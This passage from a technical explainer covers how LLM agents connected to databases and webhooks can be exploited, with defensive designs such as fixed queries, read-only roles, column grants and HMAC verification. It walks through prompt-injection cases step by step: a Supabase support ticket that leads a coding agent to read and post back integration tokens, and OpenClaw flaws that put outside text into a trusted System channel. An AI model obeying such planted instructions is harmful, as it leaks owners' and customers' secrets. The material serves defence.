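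This design is more flexible than a fixed query, but it gives the model more control. A role with permission to read orders can read all of them, and the model chooses whether to limit the result to Maria's. The shop can enforce that limit with a policy in the configuration, which can add a condition to each query, for instance that the customer number must match the one in the caller's login. The ticket agent again has no login for Maria, so the shop's own code would have to set the condition before passing on the call. The shop can also switch off the general tools and offer a few stored procedures as custom tools, which comes close to Google's fixed queries.

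The default settings need attention. All seven tools are on, including the one that deletes records. Microsoft's short setup example also gives the role `anonymous` permission for every operation on a customer table. That may be acceptable for a trial on a programmer's own computer. In production, anyone who could reach the server might be able to delete customers, if the underlying database role allowed it. For the support agent, this part of the configuration would be enough:

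```json
"dml-tools": {
  "describe-entities": true,
  "read-records": true,
  "aggregate-records": false,
  "create-record": false,
  "update-record": false,
  "delete-record": false,
  "execute-entity": false
}
```

The shop should also write its list of entities by hand. Data API builder can instead generate the configuration by inspecting the database each time it starts. This is convenient if tables change often, but a new table could become available to agents without anyone deciding to expose it.

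### Text in the returned rows

Binding stops a parameter's value from changing the query, but it doesn't stop the agent from following instructions in the text the query returns. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a merchant who hides an instruction in a tea's description, telling the agent to delete a table. An agent asked to summarise the products reads the description and obeys, and this could happen even if the query was correctly parameterised.

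Even if a model's interface has separate fields for the developer's instructions and for tool results, the model still receives both as one text, so the separation is not equivalent to binding. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases but most had not yet dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to their applications. The software industry has no complete fix to make the default this time.

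Fixed queries limit the damage an attacker can do. An attacker who fully controlled the model while it handled Maria's ticket could use `find_my_order` to look up only her orders, but could use `execute_sql` to look up everyone's.

The choice of columns also matters. The shop's view contains order numbers, dates, statuses and item names, none of which customers write. If the shop let outside merchants name their own products, the item column would contain untrusted input.

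#### What researchers have measured

There is little measured evidence on injection through generated SQL. In a study by Pedro and colleagues, a chatbot turned plain-language requests into harmful SQL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian later tried similar techniques on newer models without success. This is only weak evidence of safety, because they did not try to improve the attacks or report a success rate for SQL.

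They did measure what happens when an attacker plants text for an agent to read later. In their test application, the attacker hid an instruction in a concert review. When an innocent user asked about the concert, the agent read the review and might then fetch an internal page it should not have accessed. The agent retrieved the review through a web request rather than SQL, but text planted in a database row would expose the model to the same risk.

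Each of the seven models had ten trials in April 2026. Llama 3.3 70B followed the planted instruction six times and GPT-oss 120B five times. The other five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, never did. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian then added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt and told the models to refuse all others. In this second test, GPT-oss 120B never followed the planted instruction, but Llama followed it all ten times. The attack text now also claimed that the list had changed, so the stricter prompt may not have caused Llama's increase.

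The zeros are encouraging, but ten trials can't establish a low failure rate. Even if the trials were independent, a model that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. They weren't independent, because each set of ten took place in one conversation.

### The cost in flexibility

Letting an agent write its own SQL is attractive because many people who need answers from a database can't write queries, but the accuracy of generated queries is still limited. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives 81.67% as the strongest published test result on BIRD, a benchmark with 12,751 pairs of questions and queries from 95 databases. At that rate, roughly one answer in five or six is wrong. A wrong query often returns a plausible table, so someone who can't read SQL may not notice the error. A fixed query can be wrong too, but a programmer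 can test it before any customer depends on it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that give up some flexibility for security. They follow from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Two of the designs are especially relevant to the shop.

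In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions, which can be SQL queries with placeholders. The model never sees the result. The shop's code would run the query and put the kettle's delivery date into a prewritten reply, so the replies would be rather stiff. The pattern gives more protection than a fixed query alone, because the Google and Microsoft tools normally return their rows to the model.

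The context-minimisation pattern allows more natural replies. The code deletes Maria's ticket from the model's context after the query, and the model writes the reply from the order's details and a cleaned-up version of the request. Instructions hidden in the ticket can no longer shape the reply directly, but if Maria also asked about a refund, the reply may not address it.

Summers and colleagues object that such patterns restrict agents to predefined queries, so developers have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is a fair description of the action selector, but not of the data analysis agent in the same paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. In that design, the model writes its own SQL and the code to analyse the results, but it can't read the results, so hostile text in the database never reaches a model. This also means the agent can't notice that a result is incomplete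 and try another query. A hostile user can still attack the agent through the question.

Summers and colleagues would rather let the agent write any query and have the database control what reaches the model. In their design, each stored row is marked as sanitised or unsanitised, and rows written by users or agents start out unsanitised. The database works out which stored rows contributed to each row of a result. It then removes any result that depends on an unsanitised row.

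The prototype, FlowGuard, does this by rewriting the query, and it added almost no time to most of the benchmark queries tested. The experiment used a policy about the number of contributing rows and measured only speed, not whether the method stops prompt injection.

The proposed policy is also very strict. If one order from last month is unsanitised, the database withholds even the total number of orders for that month, although a number can't contain instructions. And somebody has to decide what counts as sanitised. A pattern can confirm that a field contains only a date, but one that looks for instructions in ordinary prose has the same weakness as a list of forbidden phrases.

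The objection is weaker than it might seem for the support agent, because the programmers have to foresee only what data customers will ask about, not every question. Suppose Maria asks whether any of her orders in the past year went to an old address. The shop may have no query for that question, but it can have one that returns all of a customer's orders for the year with their delivery addresses. Most customers have few enough orders that the model can read them and find the answer. Maria may have typed some of those addresses herself, but the lookup still returns only her own orders. If no query fits, the agent can pass the ticket to an employee, and the shop can later check which of these tickets justify a new query.

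Fixed queries are unlikely to help a manager who wants to know which suppliers' kettles arrive late most often, because the programmers probably didn't foresee the question. The answer may also depend on a million rows, far too many for the model to read. The data-analysis design seems better here. The model writes SQL that runs under a read-only role, and the result goes to the manager as a table or chart without passing back through the model. The manager should also get the SQL, so that somebody who knows the database can check it before the shop drops a supplier.

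## The Supabase support-ticket demonstration: what read-only access can still leak

The shop's programmers probably use agents too. A programmer fixing the order page might have a coding assistant with much more database access than the support agent, and might ask it what customers have been complaining about. In mid-2025, the AI security company General Analysis showed how a stranger could exploit this. Its demonstration used Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

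### From the ticket to the tokens and back

Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes General Analysis's account. Customers could write support tickets, which went into the same database as a private table called `integration_tokens`. The attack then went as follows:

1. An attacker opened a ticket containing instructions for an AI assistant.
2. A developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets.
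3. Cursor's agent fetched them through Supabase's MCP server, so the model read the attacker's instructions.
4. The model obeyed and queried `integration_tokens`.
5. It then added the contents to the attacker's ticket as a new message, which the attacker could open and read.

The attacker needed no database account, and the developer had asked an ordinary question. The SQL was valid, and the agent's role had permission to run it.

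An integration token lets one service act in another, so the damage could spread well beyond the database. A company can't make a leaked token secret again the way it can restore a deleted table from a backup, so it has to find and replace every token in the table.

This was a demonstration, not a theft from a real company. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) says nobody had reported a customer data leak through MCP. This is somewhat reassuring, but a victim might not notice such a leak, since the only visible sign could be an odd message in an old ticket.

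Supabase first disputed the setup, because no security team would have approved it. The company then accepted that many of its customers have no security team. These customers build software alone, largely by instructing an AI, and work directly on the production database, which holds real users' data.

### Row-level security and the service key

General Analysis had row-level security switched on. An administrator enables it for a table and then writes policies, which are conditions that PostgreSQL checks for each row. A policy for ticket messages might look like this:

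```sql
ALTER TABLE support_messages ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "customers read their own messages"
  ON support_messages
  FOR SELECT
  TO authenticated
  USING (auth.uid() = customer_id);
```

Supabase uses the role `authenticated` for logged-in users, and `auth.uid()` returns the current user's ID. If Maria requests every message in the table, PostgreSQL returns only the rows with her ID. This policy covers only reading, so customers need another one to add messages. A table with row-level security and no policies returns no rows to an ordinary role, which would suit `integration_tokens`.

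According to the PostgreSQL documentation, superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass row-level security policies. A table's owner normally bypasses them too, but can choose to be subject to them.

General Analysis says that Cursor's agent worked under Supabase's `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security. Supabase's *Why is my service role key client getting RLS errors* confirms that a program using the service key always bypasses it, so no policy on `integration_tokens` would have stopped the agent from reading the table. Such a key is useful for trusted server code that needs everyone's rows, for example to produce a monthly sales report.

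Supabase objects to the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, because the database still enforces the policies. But Supabase concedes that the server had higher privileges in this case. PostgreSQL behaved as documented and the policies gave no protection, so the disagreement is mostly about wording.

Moving the agent to a role subject to the policies would help, but somebody also has to decide whose rows the agent may see. If a policy lets staff read all tickets and the agent runs as a member of staff, an attacker can still use a hostile ticket to obtain everyone else's tickets.

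A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, suggests that whenever an agent reads a user's data, it should lose any permissions that user doesn't have. This extends the rule David C proposed for a single ticket. The commenter expects it to be very hard to get right, and the developer's question is an example of why. If the agent reads ten tickets from ten customers, it can then access only data that all ten may see, which is probably public anyway.

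### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the general problem. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

The demonstration combined private data (the token table), untrusted content (the ticket) and a way to send data out (permission to add a message). People often create this combination by connecting several MCP servers that are each fairly harmless alone. Willison points out that Supabase's server had all three elements by itself, as GitHub's had earlier. GitHub's server could read issues filed by strangers, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that outsiders may be able to see.

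The trifecta is useful because a developer can usually see from the agent's tools and permissions which of the three elements it has, without predicting whether a model will obey a particular message. Removing any one element prevents the theft.

Supabase restates the trifecta as access to private data, automatic tool calls and a model that interprets language. This version is much less useful because it describes nearly every database agent, including those that never read text from outsiders.

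The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete records can do serious harm even if it has no way to send data out.

### What read-only mode stops

Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode when the demonstration appeared. According to Supabase, the server in this mode runs SQL as a read-only Postgres user. The database role therefore blocks writes, unlike the checks that researchers bypassed in the three Postgres tools. With read-only mode on, the agent could not have added the message to the ticket.

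The mode also turns off other tools that make changes, including one that deploys Edge Functions, small programs that run on Supabase's servers. If that tool had stayed available, an agent that couldn't write to the ticket might have deployed a program to send the data elsewhere.

With read-only access, the agent can still read the token table. Once the tokens are in the model's context, the attacker can get them through any other channel that sends data out, and Willison considers the possible channels almost limitless. For example, the agent can put the tokens in the address of a web request, of an image that the editor loads from the attacker's server, or of a link that the developer clicks.

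Coding agents often have several ways to send data out because they fetch documentation, run commands and publish code. A developer could also set up Supabase's server in read-only mode, add a web-browsing tool later, and reopen the leak without changing anything in the database.

A SELECT query can itself send data out of the database, because some PostgreSQL extensions add functions that make web requests. A read-only transaction doesn't necessarily block these functions, so the administrator should revoke the agent's permission to run them, as with the SECURITY DEFINER functions that can cancel orders.

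Read-only database access removes none of the three parts of the trifecta for the shop's support agent. The agent has to read strangers' tickets and reply to them, so data can always leave through `post_reply`. The shop can limit only the agent's access to private data, which it does by having its own code set the customer number in every query.

Supabase ranks prompt injection as the top concern even in read-only mode, though it says most people worry mainly about an agent deleting or changing data.

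### Other ways to break the chain

#### Project scoping

A Supabase project contains a database and the services around it. Supabase says the MCP server can reach every project in the organisation unless the developer restricts it to one. That restriction would have protected the company's other projects, but it would not have stopped this attack, because the tickets and tokens were in the same project. If the tokens were in a separate project, the restriction would keep an agent that reads tickets from reaching them.

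#### A narrower role

A role that can read only the ticket tables would have blocked the query on `integration_tokens`. This protection holds even if the model follows the attacker's instructions, and however many ways the agent has to send data out. But an attacker could still obtain other customers' tickets.

The documented options for Supabase's server don't include a choice of database role, so a company that wants a custom role needs a different server. Supabase publishes a second MCP server for connecting an application's own users through its web interface, PostgREST. Supabase describes this server as a way to use the application's existing permissions and row-level security policies.

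#### Separate agents for tickets and SQL

Another commenter on Hacker News proposes using one model context to read tickets and another to run SQL, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. The commenter says that Cursor can't do this because it has a single context, and that connecting it to a production database is insane.

Supabase similarly suggests CaMeL to companies that control the whole system, including the model. In this design, a quarantined model handles untrusted data and a privileged model controls what the system does.

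The separation fails if hostile text can pass from one agent to the other. If the first agent writes a free-form summary of each ticket for the second to read, the summary could repeat the attacker's instructions. The code should instead pass only a few fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a category from a list.

The agent that runs SQL could also simply query the ticket table and read the messages there. PostgreSQL can prevent this with permissions on individual columns:

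```sql
GRANT SELECT (ticket_id, status, opened_on)
  ON support_tickets TO sql_agent;
```

If `sql_agent` has no other permission on the table, it can count the open tickets or find the oldest one, but it can't read what customers wrote. With this restriction, the attacker's instructions in the demonstration would never have reached the model that had access to the tokens.

#### Human approval

Many MCP clients, including Cursor, can ask the user to approve each tool call. A developer who had asked for the latest tickets might well have noticed a query on `integration_tokens` and refused it. Refusing the later attempt to add a message would also have stopped the leak, provided the agent had no other way to send the data out.

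Approval depends on someone reading each request. Supabase warns that users will tire of this and that part of a request may be off the screen. It recommends caution with the "Always approve" option. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on three of its plans. In this mode, Claude Code asks for approval less often.

Supabase's server can now request its own confirmation before running destructive SQL, if the client supports this. Supabase cautions that the check may miss some destructive operations, that users can switch it off, and that some clients can answer automatically. The check probably wouldn't have stopped the attack in the demonstration, because reading a table and adding a message aren't destructive.

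An unattended agent has nobody to approve its tool calls. For agents that monitor a project, Supabase advises developers to approve in advance only the read-only tools the job needs, and to restrict them to one project. If the agent finds that something should change, it should stop and recommend the change.

### Supabase's later changes

In September 2025, Supabase advised its customers never to connect agents directly to production data. It recommended using a development database or anonymised records instead, which removes private data from the trifecta. When it launched a hosted version of the server a month later, Supabase repeated that the server was for development, not for production databases.

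The advice has since become less strict. By November 2026, Supabase's documentation allowed connecting to a production project if the task required it, with read-only mode, project scoping, few tools and narrow queries. Supabase's *Changelog* also records that the company began offering prepared prompts for agents that watch a customer's project in September 2026. The looser advice is realistic, since many developers were using production databases anyway, but it makes the remaining controls more important. Even a project's logs can contain untrusted input, such as URLs that strangers have requested.

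Supabase has made several of its other defaults safer. The company says that in 2025 it turned on row-level security by default for tables created in its dashboard. It also introduced secret keys that customers can revoke individually, to replace the long-lived service key. The new keys limit the damage after a leak, but they still give elevated access, so an agent that holds one remains a risk.

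Supabase made a larger change to grants, the permissions that decide whether a role can use a table at all. It used to give three roles, including `service_role`, permission to read and change every new table in the `public` schema. In April 2026, it announced that new tables would need explicit grants before its web interface could reach them. This became the default for new projects on 30 May, with existing projects to follow on 30 October. Supabase explained that agents and scripts now create many tables that no one reviews.

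This could have helped in the demonstration, because a role exempt from row-level security still needs permission to use the table. Under the new default, `service_role` can't read a new token table until somebody grants it access. But existing tables keep their old grants, and the change doesn't restrict an agent that connects as the table's owner.

Supabase took longer to restrict access tokens. Until August 2026, as Supabase explained at the time, a personal access token carried all of its owner's account permissions in every project. Tokens with narrower permissions became generally available on 6 October and now work with the MCP server. According to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, the dashboard creates these by default, but developers can still create full-access tokens, and the login command in Supabase's command-line tool does so automatically.

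The new permissions cover whole services, such as the database or its logs, so a company still needs a restricted database role to let an agent read the tickets but not `integration_tokens`.

Some safe settings are also still optional. In November 2026, the server address on Supabase's setup page did not include read-only mode or a project restriction unless the developer selected them. A developer who copied the default address would get an agent that could write to every project it could reach.

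### Warnings to the model and measured resistance

Supabase also tried to make models less likely to follow malicious instructions. Its server now surrounds query results with a warning not to follow any instructions in the data. An engineer at the company explained on Hacker News that automated tests check whether the attack still works on less capable models. The published attacks stopped working after the change, even on Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model.

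Testing weak models makes sense because Supabase doesn't choose which model its customers connect. But the engineer said the warnings mitigate the problem without solving it, and gave no success rate. Supabase also experimented with models that flag dangerous content. It later listed both the warnings and these models under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong" and concluded that guardrails alone aren't enough.

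Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's test with the concert review resembled the Supabase attack, and five of their seven models never obeyed the planted instruction. But that instruction was to fetch an internal web page, not to query a database, and the tool results did not include the warning that Supabase adds. Newer models may be better at resisting such instructions.

Their ten trials per model are far too few to show that a model is safe enough to have access to secrets. If a model resists 100 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

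Even a rate that low applies only to attacks like those in the test. A serious attacker can practise on a private copy of the same setup and send the shop only a message that has already worked. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security.

A model that resists most injections is still useful for work in which mistakes do little harm. The shop could reasonably let such a model sort tickets by topic, since a successful injection would only put a ticket in the wrong queue. The shop should not give the same model access to `integration_tokens`, because a single successful injection could force it to replace every token in the table.

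## OpenClaw's webhook endpoint: a verified sender and untrusted text

In the Supabase demonstration, the agent acted only after a developer asked about the latest tickets. A webhook can start an agent while nobody is watching, so the receiving code has to check that a request is genuine and limit what the resulting run may do. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, got several parts of this wrong in the first half of 2026. Its security advisories give enough detail to distinguish the mistakes.

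OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, connects a language model to chat apps, email and tools. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run any shell command, read and write files, and send messages. The owner can turn on a webhook endpoint. A request to `/hooks/wake` passes an event to the agent, and a request to `/hooks/agent` starts a separate run. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. The webhook flaws therefore matter most to owners who have opened the Gateway to outside services.

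### Checking who sent a request

Anyone who learns a webhook's address can send requests to it. To recognise genuine requests, the receiver can require an HMAC signature, a code that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret. The receiver repeats the calculation on the message it received. If the two codes match, the sender knew the secret and nobody altered the message on the way.

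For a hash function H, a secret K and a message m, the code is:

```
HMAC(K, m) = H( (K ⊕ a) ‖ H( (K ⊕ b) ‖ m ) )
```

Here a and b are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. Hashing the secret and the message together only once would be unsafe with SHA-256, the usual hash function, because someone who saw the result could calculate a valid code for a longer message without knowing the secret. The outer hash prevents this.

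Standard Webhooks is a shared format for such signatures, which OpenAI and the automation company Zapier both use. Each request has three headers: `webhook-id`, `webhook-timestamp` and `webhook-signature`. As Zapier's *Verify signatures* specifies, the signature covers the ID, the timestamp and the body, joined by full stops. A receiver could check it like this:

```python
import base64, hashlib, hmac, time

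def is_genuine(headers, raw_body, secret):
    key = base64.b64decode(secret.removeprefix("whsec_"))
    if not key:
        raise ValueError("No webhook secret configured")

    msg_id = headers["webhook-id"]
    timestamp = headers["webhook-timestamp"]
    if abs(time.time() - int(timestamp)) > 300:
        return False

    signed = f"{msg_id}.{timestamp}.".encode() + raw_body
    expected = base64.b64encode(
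        hmac.new(key, signed, hashlib.sha256).digest())

    for part in headers["webhook-signature"].split():
        version, _, value = part.partition(",")
        if version == "v1" and hmac.compare_digest(
                value.encode(), expected):
            return True
    return False
```

The signature calculation needs the body's exact bytes. `{"qty": 1}` and `{"qty":1}` contain the same data, but the extra space gives them different signatures. Many web frameworks parse JSON automatically, and a programmer who converts the parsed data back into text may reject genuine requests. OpenAI's sample code therefore reads the body as plain text.

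`compare_digest` takes the same time no matter where the two codes differ. An ordinary comparison may stop at the first wrong character, so a guess with more correct characters takes slightly longer to fail. Osigu's *Signature verification*, a guide for developers, warns that an attacker who can measure response times could work out the right signature piece by piece. A SHA-256 signature has 43 variable characters with at most 64 possibilities each, so this would take at most 2,752 different guesses instead of about 2²⁵⁶. Network delays make the measurement difficult, but `compare_digest` is as easy to use as an ordinary comparison.

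The check for an empty key makes the function fail closed, meaning it refuses requests when something is missing. CraftedSignal's *Webhook* (2026), a feed of vulnerability reports, describes a payment handler that accepted an empty secret, its default. Anyone can compute an HMAC with an empty key, so users could credit their own accounts without paying. In the code above, a missing header also raises an error, which the server has to treat as a refusal.

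OpenClaw's connection to Feishu, a workplace chat app, failed open in a similar way. The owner could configure a verification token, an encryption key or both, but only the key provided cryptographic verification. GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026) explains that with the token alone, OpenClaw could accept forged events from anyone able to reach the endpoint. The forger could impersonate a colleague and perhaps trigger tools that the owner's policy allowed. OpenClaw now refuses to run in webhook mode without the key and rejects events with a missing or invalid signature.

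A signature check can also fail if it relies on false information. Some telephone services sign the request's web address, so the receiver has to know the address to which the request was sent. An application behind a reverse proxy (a server that passes requests on to it) often gets that address from headers the proxy adds. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin*, some installations trusted these forwarded headers even when the client could have written them, which could let forged requests pass verification. The corrected plugin ignores such headers unless the owner has listed the proxy as trusted. The flaw, CVE-2026-28465, affected only owners who had installed and enabled the plugin.

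OpenClaw's *Webhooks* describes a general hook endpoint that uses a shared token instead of signatures. Anyone who finds a logged request with its headers has the token and can write new requests, whereas a logged request with an HMAC signature exposes only that one message. A long random token is probably adequate for the owner's own scripts over an encrypted connection. For events from an outside company, the shop would do better to verify the company's signature in its own code first.

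OpenClaw also limited the rate of webhook requests only after they passed authentication, so wrong guesses at a secret didn't count toward the limit. This endangered short secrets made up by a person, but no one could realistically guess a random 32-byte secret. OpenClaw's Microsoft Teams connection parsed the request body before checking the sender, which let strangers overload the server. A parsing error in n8n, an automation program, was worse because it exposed the key that encrypts stored credentials. A receiver should therefore cap the body's size, count failed attempts and verify the raw bytes before parsing them.

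### Copies of genuine requests

An attacker who finds a complete signed request, for instance in a log, can send it again. Svix's *What is a replay attack?* explains that the signature is still valid because the copy is identical to the original. Svix delivers webhooks for other businesses and helped create Standard Webhooks.

Suppose a help desk signs an event at 12:00:00 and the shop accepts events up to 300 seconds old. A copy sent at 12:06:40 fails because it is 400 seconds old. If the attacker updates the timestamp, the signature no longer matches. But a copy sent at 12:03:20 is 200 seconds old and passes the age and signature checks. The shop can reject that copy only if it has stored the event's ID. Otherwise Maria might get two replies about her kettle, or two refunds if the agent can issue them.

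The ID must be part of what the sender signs, or an attacker could change it. Zendesk uses its own header names, so the shop has to adapt the code above and choose an identifier that Zendesk's signature covers.

Svix recommends keeping message IDs for five to ten minutes when the timestamp window is five minutes. Ten is safer because the code above also accepts timestamps up to five minutes in the future. If the shop's clock is five minutes slow, a message stays valid for ten minutes after it arrives.

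Even keeping IDs for ten minutes isn't enough to catch a sender's own retries. OpenAI retries for up to 72 hours if it doesn't get a success response within a few seconds. A retry after an hour has the same ID but needs a new timestamp, or the receiver would reject it as stale. By then, a store that keeps IDs for ten minutes will have deleted that ID. The shop should keep IDs for as long as the sender may retry.

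Retries are a particular problem for agents because a run with several tool calls can take longer than a few seconds. The shop's server should verify the request, record the ID and the pending job in one database transaction, and respond at once. The agent can then work through the jobs separately. Using one transaction prevents a crash from saving the ID without its job. If that happened, the server would ignore the retry as a duplicate and the job would be lost.

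OpenClaw tried to detect replayed requests from Plivo, a telephone service, but reordering the parameters in a request's web address could get a copy past the check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41395* (2026) traces the flaw to two pieces of code that treated the same address differently. The signature check sorted the parameters first, so a reordered copy still had a valid signature. The replay check used the address exactly as it arrived, so it treated the copy as a new request. The copy could then trigger duplicate call processing. Both checks should use the same sorted address.

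### Replacing a secret

If a webhook secret leaks, the owner has to replace it and make sure the old one stops working. OpenClaw's `secrets.reload` command loads new secrets. Corgea's *OpenClaw* reports that the connections to Slack and Zalo, two chat services, could keep accepting the old secret for a while after this command. Until owners installed the fix, they could work around the problem by restarting the connection after each change.

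A planned replacement needs some overlap because the sender and receiver rarely switch at the same instant, so Standard Webhooks allows several signatures in one header. Sent's *Verifying Webhook Signatures* describes a messaging service that signs each request with both secrets for 24 hours. After a leak, the receiver should switch to the new secret immediately and refuse the old one, even if it loses a few events. This is worth testing with a request signed with the old secret, which the server should reject.

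### Outside text in the System channel

Even if Maria's ticket passes every check so far, its text is still untrusted input. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* advises owners to treat webhook payloads as untrusted even when their own systems deliver them.

OpenClaw presents some events to the model in a trusted channel marked `System:`, and models generally learn in training to give system instructions more weight than other text. OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) describes how the text of an authenticated wake request ended up in this channel. In effect, OpenClaw treated the text as trusted because it had verified the sender, even when the sender had only passed the text along.

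This was one of several such mistakes. When the project was still called Clawdbot, it gave the model the text of incoming emails as a trusted prompt, according to Clawdbot's *fix(security): prevent prompt injection via external hooks*. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) records that Slack channel metadata was treated similarly until February 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) reports that output from background programs reached the `System:` channel.

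The next flaw, CVE-2026-43534, was in the events that OpenClaw created about its webhooks. According to *GHSA-7G8C-CFR3-VQQR* (2026), published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, OpenClaw marked these events as trusted even though they could include a hook name supplied from outside. The fix cleans the names and marks the events as untrusted. Programmers easily overlook names, subject lines and channel topics because they look like labels, but a stranger can often write them.

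### What labelling can do

OpenClaw now surrounds outside text with markers that identify it as external and untrusted, and usually adds a warning to the model. A capable model can use the markers to tell a customer's complaint from the owner's instructions.

Special markers separate the turns in the text that a chat model receives. Some self-hosted servers may treat the same markers as real when they appear inside a ticket, so a stranger could forge the start of a system message. OpenClaw removes the common markers from outside text, much as a program escapes an apostrophe in SQL. This prevents that one kind of forgery for the markers OpenClaw recognises.

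The label does not limit what the model can do after reading the text. OpenClaw's documentation cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks in 41 scenarios, in which 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better, but the contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user. An unattended support agent has no user to hide the action from, so these figures may understate its risk. OpenClaw also cites success rates above 80% when human attackers adapt to leading defences.

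Labels can also be missing. In its audit *When AI Agents Browse Unprotected*, mint.security found that OpenClaw 2026.2.9 labelled pages from its own web tool but not pages that the agent downloaded with a shell command. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) built a benchmark that covers seven of the ways outside text can reach agents such as OpenClaw. An owner can also switch the labels off for individual hooks, though OpenClaw recommends this only for brief debugging.

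### Runs with the owner's permissions

David C's rule is that an agent's privileges should drop while it reads a stranger's text. OpenClaw has a similar rule for heartbeats, the periodic runs in which the agent looks for things to do. A heartbeat can run with the owner's authority, but OpenClaw is supposed to reduce that authority if untrusted events are waiting.

According to CIRCL's *GHSA-G2HM-779G-VM32* (2026), the check for this reduction omitted webhook wake events (CVE-2026-43566), so a run could read a stranger's text and keep owner-like authority. The fix adds these events to the check. In version 2026.4.10, OpenClaw had already fixed the same omission for messages about finished background commands (OSV's *CVE-2026-43578*, 2026).

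VulnCheck classifies both flaws as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, the same fault that broke the read-only mode in AWS's Postgres server. It would be safer to give every run low authority and raise it only for events on a short list, such as a message from the authenticated owner. OpenClaw made this kind of change to its configuration controls. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* explains that OpenClaw used to block agents from changing a list of forbidden settings, but now lets them change only a few permitted ones because the model "is not a trusted principal".

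OpenClaw can pass a run to a bundled command-line program, which gets tools from a local MCP server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53814* (2026) reports that the server gave this program the owner's access even when a webhook had started the run. The researcher's example was a change to scheduled tasks, which could continue to act after the run ended. An attacker needed a valid hook token to exploit the flaw, and it did not affect owners who had webhooks switched off.

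OpenClaw gives each incoming email its own session, which keeps the text of one email out of the context of the next, but the agent has the same tools and files in every session. OpenClaw recommends using a separate reader agent with few or no tools for such mail. The owner also has to restrict messages between agents, because by default any agent can contact any other.

### OpenClaw's trust model and the severity ratings

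OpenClaw describes itself as an assistant for one owner or for a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares the same authority to use its tools. People who don't trust each other need separate Gateways, preferably on separate machines or user accounts.

OpenClaw does not treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. It closes such reports without action unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running commands). The flaws above qualified because OpenClaw's code broke the project's own rules about who or what to trust. OpenClaw won't issue an advisory if text in a properly labelled ticket causes the model to misuse a tool it is allowed to use. This is a defensible way to sort reports, since no patch can make a model immune to prompt injection, but it means that a lack of open advisories isn't evidence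 that an agent is safe to expose to strangers.

The AI security company HiddenLayer objects in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* that OpenClaw leaves many security decisions to the model. OpenClaw's documentation now tells owners to assume that attackers can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance. The defaults are looser than that advice, since sandboxing is optional and commands on the owner's machine run without approval. OpenClaw calls the lack of approval intentional for a single trusted owner, but it is much harder to justify once webhooks bring in other people's text.

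GitHub rated two of the flaws moderate, but VulnCheck scored one at 9.3 out of 10 (NVD, *CVE-2026-43534*, 2026) and the other at 9.1 (OSV, *CVE-2026-43566*, 2026). For the second flaw, VulnCheck assumed an attacker with no privileges, while GitHub's rating under the same scoring system assumed some privileges. Owners should ask who can put text into the events on their own installation.

| Flaw | What an attacker needed | Severity | Fixed in |
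|---|---|---|---|
| Feishu token (CVE-2026-32974) | Access to the endpoint | GitHub: high | 2026.3.12 |
| Plivo replay (CVE-2026-41395) | A captured signed request | OSV's *CVE-2026-41395* (2026): 8.2 | 2026.3.28 |
| Old secrets (CVE-2026-53830) | The old secret | Corgea: 6.5 | 2026.4.22 |
| Wake text in the `System:` channel (GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f) | Text in an authenticated wake request | OSV: 8.5 | 2026.4.8 |
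| Trusted hook names (CVE-2026-43534) | Control of a hook's name | GitHub: moderate; VulnCheck: 9.3 | 2026.4.10 |
| Owner authority kept (CVE-2026-43566) | Text in a wake event | GitHub: moderate; VulnCheck: 9.1 | 2026.4.14 |
| Owner's MCP tools (CVE-2026-53814) | A valid hook token | GitLab: 8.4 | 2026.5.20 |

The wake flaw's severity score of 8.5 is based on an attacker with local access, which fits OpenClaw's design as a personal assistant. If a Gateway receives events from the internet, its owner should treat the flaw as reachable from the internet.

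The US cybersecurity agency CISA had no record of attacks using either authority flaw when it assessed them. It assessed CVE-2026-43566 about three hours after publication, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-43566* (2026), and CVE-2026-53814 a day after, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-53814*. Because the assessments were so early, they provide little evidence about what happened later.

### The order of checks for the support agent

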